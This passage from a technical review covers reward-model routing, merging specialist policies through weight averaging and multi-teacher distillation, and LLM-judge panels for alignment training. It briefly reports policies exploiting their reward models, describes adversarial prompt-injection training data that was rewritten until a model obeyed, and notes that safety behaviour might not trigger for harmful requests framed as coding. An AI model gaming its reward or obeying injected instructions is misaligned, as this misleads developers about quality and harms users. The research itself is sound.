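|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for each test | 61.9 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Vote weighted by agreement | 61.7 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| Random choice | 58.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| LASER | 60.5 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 61.0 | 63.2 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
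| BayesianRouter, offline part only | 61.6 | 64.4 | 57.5 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | **63.2** | **66.2** | **58.8** | **75.7** | **57.4** |

BayesianRouter scored highest on all five tests. Its lead over the best single reward model ranged from 0.4 points on MMLU to 2.5 points on MT-Bench, where 2.5 points is two of the 80 prompts. On GSM8K the lead was about 15 of 1,319 questions. The results have no error bars, and the three chat benchmarks all test the same policy, so winning all five is weaker evidence than it seems. But developers rarely know in advance which reward model will be best, and BayesianRouter's lead over a randomly chosen one was larger, at 1.3 to 6.3 points.

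LASER did worse than a majority vote on all five tests, whereas its own paper found that it did better than averaging the scores. One difference is that the pool in these five tests contained models trained as reward models, not chat models used as reward models.

The offline part alone did about as well as the strongest reward model, and tests of label accuracy suggest why it didn't do better. On new pairs from one of the datasets used to train the router, the reward model it chose was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, which the router had not seen, its choices were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the best single model, a difference of eight pairs out of 2,939. Both tests left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong. For mathematics, the router's choices were right 86.8% of the time, although one of its four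 reward models scored 90.1%. The reward models had different strengths on the new data, but the router could not predict them well enough to benefit much.

BayesianRouter saves scoring calls but not memory. In a timing test with eight reward models, it was much faster than majority voting and slightly slower than LASER. But the reward models had to stay loaded, which took up seven of the eight GPUs. The offline stage also took about 200,000 comparisons, because all four reward models had to label every pair. A training run on 20,000 prompts produces about 80,000 pairs, and labelling those with all four models would take about 320,000 comparisons. The saving on one such run is modest, but it grows if developers reuse the router.

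### What tells the router that it chose well?

The right answer isn't available during online training, so both routers use the DPO loss as a substitute. BayesianRouter subtracts a pair's loss from the average loss in the batch, then rescales the difference to a score between 0 and 1.

DPO loss measures how closely a reward model agrees with the policy. Suppose training has already moved the policy towards the first of two responses. The term inside the logistic function might then be +1 for a reward model that picks the first response, giving a loss of 0.31, and −1 for one that picks the second, giving a loss of 1.31. The first reward model gets the higher score even if the second response is better. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is 0.69 whichever response the reward model picks.

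This could create a loop in which the router favours reward models that agree with the policy, and their labels strengthen the policy's existing leanings. Wu and Lu acknowledge that the signal may favour "easy" reward models, but argue that Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models, whose labels should move the policy away from a flaw and raise the flawed reward model's loss. They also argue that good reward models give consistent labels, which are easier for the policy to learn.

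Neither defence protects against a bias that all four reward models share. For example, all four could always pick the longer response and still be perfectly consistent.

To measure how well the signal works, Wu and Lu trained policies on the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs, whose correct labels are known, and counted how often the chosen reward model was right:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.5% |
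| LASER | 85.5% |
| Online part only | 85.7% |
| Always the best single reward model | 87.7% |
| Offline part only | 87.9% |
| BayesianRouter | 88.2% |

The online signal is of some use, but a router using it alone did worse than one good reward model used throughout. Adding it to the offline part corrected only about nine more labels. This small gain makes it hard to attribute BayesianRouter's entire benchmark lead to better labels, as Wu and Lu do.

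They also tried a payout that compares the chosen model's loss with the average for all four. With no offline prior, this raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%, but it needs four scoring calls per pair, which routing is meant to avoid. The payout also still measures agreement with the policy. A pair can have only two labels, so when the reward models disagree, the payout goes to whichever side the policy already favours. It probably worked because the policy had learned from all four models and reflected their combined judgment.

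LASER's average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.9% when Nguyen and colleagues based the bandit's payout on whether the preferred response was right and the rejected one wrong, instead of on loss. The correctness payout is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong, which may leave the bandit too little to learn from, so the drop doesn't show that loss is a better measure of quality. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that self-preference may lead the bandit to favour a reward model built from the same model as the policy. Moderate random noise in the scores lowered LASER's accuracy by only about half a point, but a consistent bias would be a harder test.

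### Routing during reinforcement learning

Wu and Lu tested BayesianRouter only with DPO and left PPO for later. This matters because DPO needs only a label for the better response, while PPO needs a numerical reward for each response. If one reward model gives scores from 0 to 1 and another from −10 to 10, a response's reward could depend more on which model the router chose than on the response.

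Accuracy on labelled pairs may also be the wrong thing to predict. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced poor policies because they were built from a different starting model than the policy. Benchmark scores were a much better guide for best-of-n sampling, where their correlation with results on other tasks was 0.87 across 113 reward models.

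Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did test routing with reinforcement learning, using a different signal. Their reward model compares two responses directly and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If the pair is familiar, the reward model's verdict stands. Otherwise the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but much slower judge. The training algorithm, RLOO, calculates the advantage of response i as

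Aᵢ = average of ( rᵢ − rⱼ ) over the other responses j to the same prompt

This formula needs only differences between pairs, so the researchers could convert each of the judge's verdicts into a fixed difference (strongly positive, strongly negative or zero) and avoid separate scores.

On RM-Bench, a test designed to mislead reward models with differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and the judge 88.1%. Accuracy was 81.9% when the judge handled the most uncertain 44% of pairs, and 77.1% when it handled the same number chosen at random. The benefit to the trained policy was smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8% when the judge handled 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when the judge handled a similar number chosen at random.

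This signal depends on the reward model's training data, not on the policy's loss, so it doesn't reward agreement with the policy. But if the preferences in that data are consistently wrong, the reward model will be confidently wrong about familiar pairs, and the router will never send them to the judge.

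## Can specialists trained on separate rewards be merged into one model?

Developers can also keep the rewards separate for most of training, by training one specialist policy for each reward or domain and then merging the specialists into a single model. The merged model usually keeps most of the specialists' gains if they haven't drifted far from the model they started from. Most of the measurements cover mathematics, code and tool-using agents, with much less evidence on safety or the qualities people prefer in a conversation.

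### Averaging weights

The simplest way to merge specialists is to average their weights, as WARM does with reward models. Ramé and colleagues had applied the idea to policies a year earlier, in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). They trained copies of one fine-tuned model on different rewards and blended the results:

θ(w) = w · θ₁ + (1 − w) · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two specialists, perhaps one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Developers can choose w after training. Comparing eleven trade-offs would take eleven training runs with weighted sums of rewards, but only two with blending the weights of specialists. On tasks such as summarisation and chat, the blends came close to policies trained directly on the weighted sums.

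The exact solution behind DPO shows what a perfect blend would be. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same starting model and KL penalty, then the best policy for w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂ is

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w · π₂(y|x)^(1 − w)

Using this formula directly would require running both specialists and normalising over every possible response. Averaging their weights takes less computation, but isn't guaranteed to give the same policy.

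A variant called task arithmetic adds up the changes that training made to each specialist:

θ = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

where θ₀ is the shared starting checkpoint. A plain average of three specialists keeps only a third of each change. In task arithmetic the coefficients αᵢ can add up to more than 1, so less of each specialist's training is lost.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

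Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines the specialists' behaviour instead of their weights. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describe it as follows:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain. The specialists and the student all start from this checkpoint.
2. They train one specialist per domain, in parallel, with whatever rewards suit that domain. The finished specialists become teachers, and their weights no longer change.
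3. The student writes a response to a prompt.
4. A router sends the response to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher writes nothing, and only computes the probability it would have given to each token of the student's response.
5. Each token gets its own advantage, and the student's weights are updated.

The advantage of token yₜ is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's:

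Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ) − log π_S(yₜ)

Both probabilities take the prompt and all earlier tokens into account. Suppose the student's answer contains these two tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| "obviously" | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

The update makes "because" more likely in that position and "obviously" much less likely. If the two models give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero. Ma and colleagues limit advantages to between -5 and 5 so that one very unlikely token can't dominate an update. GRPO, by contrast, usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of how good the individual steps were.

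The teacher's probabilities carry information about the reward that trained it. In the ideal case, the teacher is the best policy for its reward r and the student is still identical to the shared checkpoint. The token advantages of a response then add up to

r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

which is the reward, rescaled and shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Distillation in effect spreads one score over all the tokens. It also passes on the reward's errors, because the student learns to match whatever the teacher learned.

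### Xiaomi's comparison of six methods

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the merged model kept:

score = (merged model − starting checkpoint) / (specialist − starting checkpoint)

A score of 0 means no improvement over the checkpoint, and 1 means that the merged model matches the specialist.

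| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.937** |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
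| Plain weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Mixed reinforcement learning puts prompts from all three domains into each batch and scores each response with its own domain's reward. The rewards are not summed, but updates for one domain can still interfere with another. Sequential training covers one domain at a time (here instruction following, then mathematics, then software), and accuracy in mathematics fell during the software stage. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers is "off-policy", because the student trains on text it did not generate, and so it is not trained to continue from its own mistakes.

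Distillation clearly beat plain averaging, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning was narrow. Distillation and mixed reinforcement learning scored almost the same in mathematics and differed by about one point in instruction following. In software, the gap was 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs. Each model attempted the software and instruction-following problems only once, so chance could explain part of the lead.

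The savings are also smaller than they look, because Ma and colleagues had already trained each specialist on 150,000 to 175,000 responses. The student then reached its teachers' level after about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. The stronger practical argument for merging is that teams can work in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

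Xiaomi used the same procedure for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, with teachers for mathematics, code, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. The merged model matched or slightly beat the relevant teacher on five of seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, for example, it scored 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the teacher and 89.3% for the starting checkpoint. It fell furthest behind on IFBench, a test of following unusual instructions, where it scored 66.7% and the teacher scored 68.9%. Ma and colleagues did not compare other merging methods at this scale, and none of the seven benchmarks measures safety or human preference.

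A second round on the smaller model raised the merged student's average score from 0.937 to 0.986. This round used new teachers for mathematics and instruction following, both trained from the merged student.

### Teachers for safety and human preferences

Several large open models are now trained with multi-teacher distillation. To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) fine-tuned one expert for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then trained each expert with GRPO, using reward models based on that domain's standards of success, and distilled all the experts into one model.

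NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters and more than ten teachers, three of which bear on safety or human preferences:

- The agentic safety teacher learned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a support ticket. A program counts an attack as resisted only if the model never makes the tool call that the attacker wanted. To produce hard cases, one Nemotron model rewrote each hidden instruction until a smaller one obeyed it.
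- The chat teacher learned from a generative reward model that compares two responses. NVIDIA had noticed that larger policies exploited smaller reward models more, so it built the new reward model on Ultra itself.
- The instruction-following and factuality teacher earned rewards for meeting instructions and for abstaining when it was uncertain. NVIDIA added preference rewards to keep its answers helpful.

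NVIDIA merged the teachers in two rounds. After the first, it trained some new teachers from the merged model, kept others, and distilled again.

A smaller successor with 120 billion parameters has a single alignment teacher. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a generative reward model compared each of this teacher's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4. The reward was the average score over a set of criteria. NVIDIA also included abstention training and a small penalty for long reasoning.

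Reflection AI used only two teachers for Beam, one for agentic work and one for alignment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the alignment teacher's rewards in detail. On factual questions, a correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. On instructions with many requirements, a response scored 1 if it met them all and 0 otherwise. For open conversation, a generative reward model compared each response with a fixed alternative on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone.

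The conversation reward was the hardest to get right. In the first version of the recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. To detect such failures, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of responses from its latest checkpoints every two weeks. Training on tasks in which the model had to question a simulated user also made it ask needless questions in ordinary chat, so Reflection AI added penalties for them. Because the alignment teacher was separate, the developers could make these repairs without retraining the agentic teacher. The merging stage used no reward on the student's responses, so it provided no further check for flaws that remained in a teacher.

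These are the most relevant results after merging:

| Model and test | Before merging | Alignment-related teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, avoiding false answers | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, IFBench | 78.4 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, long conversations | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Beam, factual knowledge index | – | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Beam, IFBench | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

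The first row gives the share of questions on which a model abstains, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Merging preserved about 80% of the teacher's improvement on this measure. Joint reinforcement learning had already raised the abstention rate from 4.8% to 46.3% before any teacher was involved. The agentic teacher scored only 0.2 on Beam's knowledge index, which penalises wrong answers, so the merged model acquired the alignment teacher's caution.

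So there is fair evidence that abstention and instruction following survive merging. NVIDIA also trained teachers for prompt injection and chat preference, but its comparison of the student with its teachers doesn't cover either. Beam's high refusal rate on harmful requests was measured on the finished model, so it doesn't by itself show how much of its teacher's safety survived.

The finished Nemotron models had mixed results on chat quality. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, which it also used to track the alignment teacher, the 120-billion-parameter model won 52.7% of comparisons and Ultra won 34.3%. But human voters on the public Text Arena rated the two about equally, at 1420 and 1426 after a correction for style, a gap within the margin of error. Ultra, the newer model, also avoided false answers less often, at 70.0% against 77.9%. The models differ in size and training data, so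 it's unclear whether merging caused either difference.

### Deciding how much each teacher counts

Merging specialists avoids adding up their scores, but developers still have to decide how much influence each one has. In the first distillation stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA sent 35% of prompts to the agentic teacher, 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to the alignment teacher and 15% to a teacher for visual tools. The last 5% went to a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, which discourages changes in areas no specialist covers. Chat improved more slowly than coding and reasoning, so in a second stage NVIDIA sent 30% of prompts to the alignment teacher and dropped the agentic and reasoning teachers.

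The second stage also used a target that combined 20% of the teacher's probability with 80% of the student's. In the earlier example, the target probability of "obviously" would be 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.324. Its advantage would shrink from −3.00 to −0.21, while that of "because" would fall from +0.69 to +0.18. Shrinking large penalties this much stabilises training but may also slow the removal of a bad habit.

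Response length can change the balance too. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, a 200-token refusal has only 1% of the weight of a 20,000-token coding session. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, measured the effect with six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The merged model recovered 91.3% of the specialists' average gain when each specialist had equal weight regardless of length, but 60.7% when the loss was averaged over all tokens. None of the six was a safety specialist, but safety answers are often short, so the same problem could affect them.

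Beam's developers set the balance mainly through routing. Safety, conversation and factual abstention went entirely to the alignment teacher, while mathematics and code went entirely to the agentic one. For instruction following and long documents, a random draw gave each teacher a 50% chance of grading a response. Over many draws, the token distribution that best satisfies both teachers is

p(v) ∝ √( q₁(v) · q₂(v) )

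where q₁(v) and q₂(v) are the probabilities that the teachers give to token v. This has the same form as the perfect blend of two policies, applied to one token at a time. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one teacher gives the first a probability of 99% while the other gives it 40%. The compromise is about 89%, not the 69.5% of an ordinary average. A very confident teacher can therefore override a hesitant one.

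Routing works best when each prompt belongs to one domain. A question about how thieves get into locked cars calls for both helpfulness and safety, so assigning it to one specialist doesn't resolve the conflict between them. Beam's alignment teacher had to learn safety, accuracy and helpfulness together, so training it required balancing several rewards before the merge.

A merged model may also behave like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looks. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by putting hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the behaviour associated with the alignment teacher. If safety behaviour also depended on such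 cues, a harmful request that looked like a routine coding task might not trigger it. The tests focused on reasoning, so they don't rule this out.

### When specialists drift too far from the student

By late 2026, researchers disagreed about how to prepare the student and whether distillation needs the student's own responses at all. Much of the disagreement concerns how far the student's text is from what the teacher would generate. When distillation uses the student's responses, the teacher can score only the text that the student generates, and its scores are less useful if the teacher would rarely have generated such text.

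In Xiaomi's experiments, for example, Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model that had not come from the shared checkpoint. At the start, its KL divergence from the student was about five times that of the original teacher. The student's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 54.5% to 65.3% with the original teacher but fell to 51.6% with the stronger one. In a version that compared the stronger teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, accuracy fell below 1%.

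A shared checkpoint isn't always enough, because a specialist can drift away from it. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, trained five specialists from one model with 4 billion parameters. Two learned through reinforcement learning and three through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how much of each specialist's gain the student recovered:

| Domain | Specialist's training | Plain distillation | Fine-tuning first | Repeated merging |
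|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Reinforcement learning | 96% | 75% | 94% |
| Instruction following | Reinforcement learning | 93% | 83% | 95% |
| Law | Fine-tuning | 25% | 55% | 78% |
| Medicine | Fine-tuning | −4% | 39% | 63% |
| Tool use | Fine-tuning | 4% | 43% | 104% |
| Average | | 42.8% | 59.0% | **86.9%** |

Plain distillation worked for the specialists trained by reinforcement learning and mostly failed for the others. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model can already produce, while fine-tuning on outside examples can teach the specialist to write things the student almost never would. The domains also differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

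NVIDIA gives a similar explanation for its weakest result, in which Ultra recovered only 17% of its reasoning teacher's gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. That teacher had learned from a large set of solutions by DeepSeek-V4. To help the student learn from distant teachers, NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned it on data from the teacher's training. This warm-up raised the distilled student's score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks, from 35.3 to 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5, but made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

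Kim and colleagues argue for merging weights instead of fine-tuning first. Their student starts as the average of the five specialists. Every 25 updates, they check its progress on held-out questions. If it has recovered 60% or less of a specialist's gain, they add 0.3 times that specialist's change in weights, then continue distilling. This method recovered 86.9% of the specialists' gains, while adding the same total amounts at the start recovered 79.0%. A merge could make the student worse at first and still lead to a better final model, so the student's score right after a merge was a poor guide to the merge's value.

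The Kuaishou experiments support this advice. The six specialists went through large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and some had drifted a long way. Liang and colleagues compared these methods:

| Method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct specialist answers | 10.7% |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging (TIES) | 42.3% |
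| Kim and colleagues' repeated merging | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97.0% |

TIES discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the directions of the remaining changes. The full recipe starts from an average of the student and all six specialists. It trains on prompts that a specialist handles better than the student, gives each specialist equal weight, and uses a frozen copy of the merged starting point as an extra teacher. A short final stage trains the skills that still lag. The recipe recovered 91.3% before that final stage. Recovery fell to 71.4% when the student started without a merge, and to 60.8% without the frozen copy.

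These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists scored 3.6 points higher than the student on average, so the gap between 79.8% and 97.0% is about 0.6 points. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Kuaishou, so the result is hard to check.

The recovery figure also depends on how researchers calculate it. Kim and colleagues average the recovery percentages of the five domains, which gives 86.9% for their method. Liang and colleagues divide the total gain of the merged model by the total gain of the specialists. That formula gives about 95% for Kim and colleagues' scores, because tool use improved by far the most and dominates the total. In the same five-domain setting, Liang and colleagues report 94.1% for repeated merging and 97.5% for their own recipe, a much smaller lead than their recipe had at Kuaishou.

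Researchers also disagree about how much of the teacher's prediction to use. The advantage formula uses only the token that the student wrote, but developers can compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, or for the whole vocabulary. Ma and colleagues found that using only the written token was slightly better, with an average score of 0.937 against 0.909. NVIDIA also preferred it, after broader comparisons did worse on some agentic tasks. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, however, it reduced recovery from 91.3% to 72.6%, and Reflection AI used the whole vocabulary for Beam. The four groups worked with different students and teachers, so their results don't show which method is better in general.

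Ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' answers may be enough to merge them, without on-policy distillation. According to Liang and colleagues, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on answers filtered for correctness can recover most of the gain when specialists stay close to the student. Xiaomi's comparison partly supports this, since fine-tuning reached 0.824 without any responses from the student. But fine-tuning recovered just 10.7% at Kuaishou, where the specialists had drifted further. Reflection AI first fine-tuned Beam on both teachers' training data and on answers the teachers had written, which it considered important for reaching their level. This alone did not recover both teachers' full performance, and on-policy distillation then closed most of the remaining gap.

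## Can the pooled judgments of several language models train another model?

A group of language models can supervise another model through ordinary text, so the models need no shared checkpoint or compatible weights. The group can write example answers for the target to imitate, or it can judge the target's own answers. Both approaches work, but in the main experiment that tested them separately, pooling verdicts helped little, since one well-chosen judge trained the target about as well as the panel did. In a later experiment, two judges worked better than either alone, but only after the responses they disagreed on were discarded. In all this work the supervising models stay fixed, unlike groups of peers that train one another.

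### Many writers and one judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset whose prompts later projects still use. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 chat models ranging from Alpaca-7B up to GPT-4, answered each of the 63,967 prompts. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so one family's style would appear on both good and bad answers and a reward model could not simply learn to prefer that style. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

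The answers were varied, but one model, GPT-4, made all the judgments. To check them, three people compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with each person about 60% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33% agreement.

A second judge would not necessarily have helped. Cui and colleagues trained a chat model with the data and compared it with GPT-3.5 on one set of prompts. The new model won 46.3% of comparisons when people judged, 61.0% when GPT-4 judged and 73.5% when Claude 3 Sonnet judged. Averaging the GPT-4 and Claude figures gives about 67%, which is further from the human figure than GPT-4's alone. Some later datasets do pool verdicts, such as *TaP* (2025), in which at least five models label each pair.

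### Several drafts, one answer

In *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a group of open models as both writers and judges, a method they call Mixture of Agents Alignment. In the first stage, WizardLM-8x22B, Qwen2-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B each answer every prompt. A fifth model, Qwen1.5-110B, is told that some of these drafts may be biased or wrong and combines them into a single answer. They then fine-tune a student model on the combined answers to about 66,000 prompts, most of them from UltraFeedback.

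In the second stage, the fine-tuned student writes five responses to each of 6,000 prompts. A panel compares the responses to each prompt in pairs, and the best and worst become a preference pair for DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 22.3 | 8.01 | 19.5 |
| after fine-tuning | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |
| after DPO | 57.2 | 8.58 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 47.4 | 8.48 | 42.0 |
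| after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 8.65 | 47.6 |
| after DPO | 63.8 | 8.91 | 55.6 |
| The group that wrote the examples | 62.5 | 9.17 | 75.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against older versions of GPT-4, with AlpacaEval 2 correcting for length, and MT-Bench gives a grade out of ten. A GPT-4 model judges all three. Llama gained more from fine-tuning and Gemma gained more from DPO. Llama's starting point is uncertain, though, because elsewhere the paper gives its scores before training as 26.1, 8.34 and 28.0. From those scores, fine-tuning added 13 points on Arena-Hard instead of 21, and nothing on MT-Bench.

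Did fine-tuning help because the examples came from several models? Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama on answers from the same five models, used in different ways:

| Example answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five, at random | 25.3 | 8.19 | 26.4 |
| All five | 27.2 | 8.17 | 26.7 |
| The best of the five, chosen by ArmoRM | 35.6 | 8.36 | 38.6 |
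| One answer combined from the drafts | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |

Training on all five answers instead of one chosen at random used five times as much data but added at most two points, so variety alone did little. Letting ArmoRM, the reward model that weights 19 attributes, pick the best answer accounted for most of the improvement on Arena-Hard. Combining the answers added another eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but only two on Arena-Hard. The answers were therefore useful mainly when another model selected from them or rewrote them.

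The group can also improve one of its own members. In a smaller test, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote drafts and Gemma combined them. Fine-tuning Gemma on the combined drafts raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.5 to 54.2 and its Arena-Hard score from 40.6 to 44.0, so the method does not depend on a stronger teacher. The test had no control in which Gemma revised several drafts of its own, so it's hard to know how much the two weaker models contributed.

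### Does the panel judge better than its best member?

In the second stage, a panel of Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B each write an assessment of two responses. Qwen2-72B then reads the three assessments and gives the verdict, without a vote. The panel judges every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour responses in a particular position.

Before the assessments, a model filters eight criteria, such as accuracy, depth and safety, down to the three most relevant. For a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, it should choose safety and not helpfulness. This filtering raised the panel's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.5% to 85.6%, with the largest gain in safety, from 88.1% to 90.6%.

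To see what pooling added, Wang and colleagues ran DPO from the same fine-tuned Llama with different judges:

| Judge for DPO | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.0 | 55.4 | 8.36 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 83.2 | 55.8 | 8.31 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.9 | 56.8 | 8.31 | **48.8** |
| Panel of all three | 85.6 | 57.2 | **8.58** | 48.3 |
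| ArmoRM | **90.4** | **57.8** | 8.56 | 42.3 |
| PairRM, an older reward model | 59.8 | 50.2 | 8.33 | 42.2 |

Gemma alone produced nearly all of the panel's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and a slightly larger gain than the panel on Arena-Hard. The panel clearly beat Gemma only on MT-Bench. Most of the second stage's benefit therefore came from running DPO with a competent judge.

The panel still has a practical advantage, because it came close to its best member, Gemma, without developers having to know which member was best. Gemma had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the three, and a developer who trusted that benchmark would have picked Llama and lost more than three points on Arena-Hard.

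The panel had mixed results against trained reward models. It was well ahead of PairRM. It was roughly level with ArmoRM on two benchmarks and six points ahead on the third. ArmoRM is much smaller than any member of the panel and scores five responses in five calls. For the same five responses, the panel compares ten pairs in two orders with four model calls per comparison, or 80 calls per prompt before criteria filtering.

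### Two judges during reinforcement learning

Liu, Harrington and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, changing only the judges and keeping the rubrics and the number of training steps the same. They tested the models trained on medical questions on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria.

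Their method has two parts. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it gives to the five digits yield an average rating E and a variance. A judge's weight is

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge is split evenly between 3 and 5. Its average rating is 4, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. If a second judge is certain of a 3, its weight is 1, and the combined rating is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.33, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

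The other part is a filter for responses whose two ratings differ by more than a threshold, which was 1.2 points in the medical runs. Each of these responses gets the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the policy.

GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers. Because it was also one of the training judges, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, grade most of the policies again:

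| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted with filter | **36.4** | **35.5** |

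Training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's judgments produced a worse policy than training on DeepSeek's alone. With the filter, this pair beat DeepSeek under one grader and lost to it under the other. The full method with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini beat the best single judge under both graders, by 2.5 and 2.3 points. This result is the best evidence so far that a panel can train a better policy than any of its members can.

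The result is very sensitive to the filter's threshold. On half of the HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 36.5 with the chosen threshold, 33.7 with a slightly looser one and 23.5 with a slightly stricter one, so a small change in the threshold moved the score by far more than the panel's lead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with exact answers, the panel's lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points across five training runs, which is not statistically significant.

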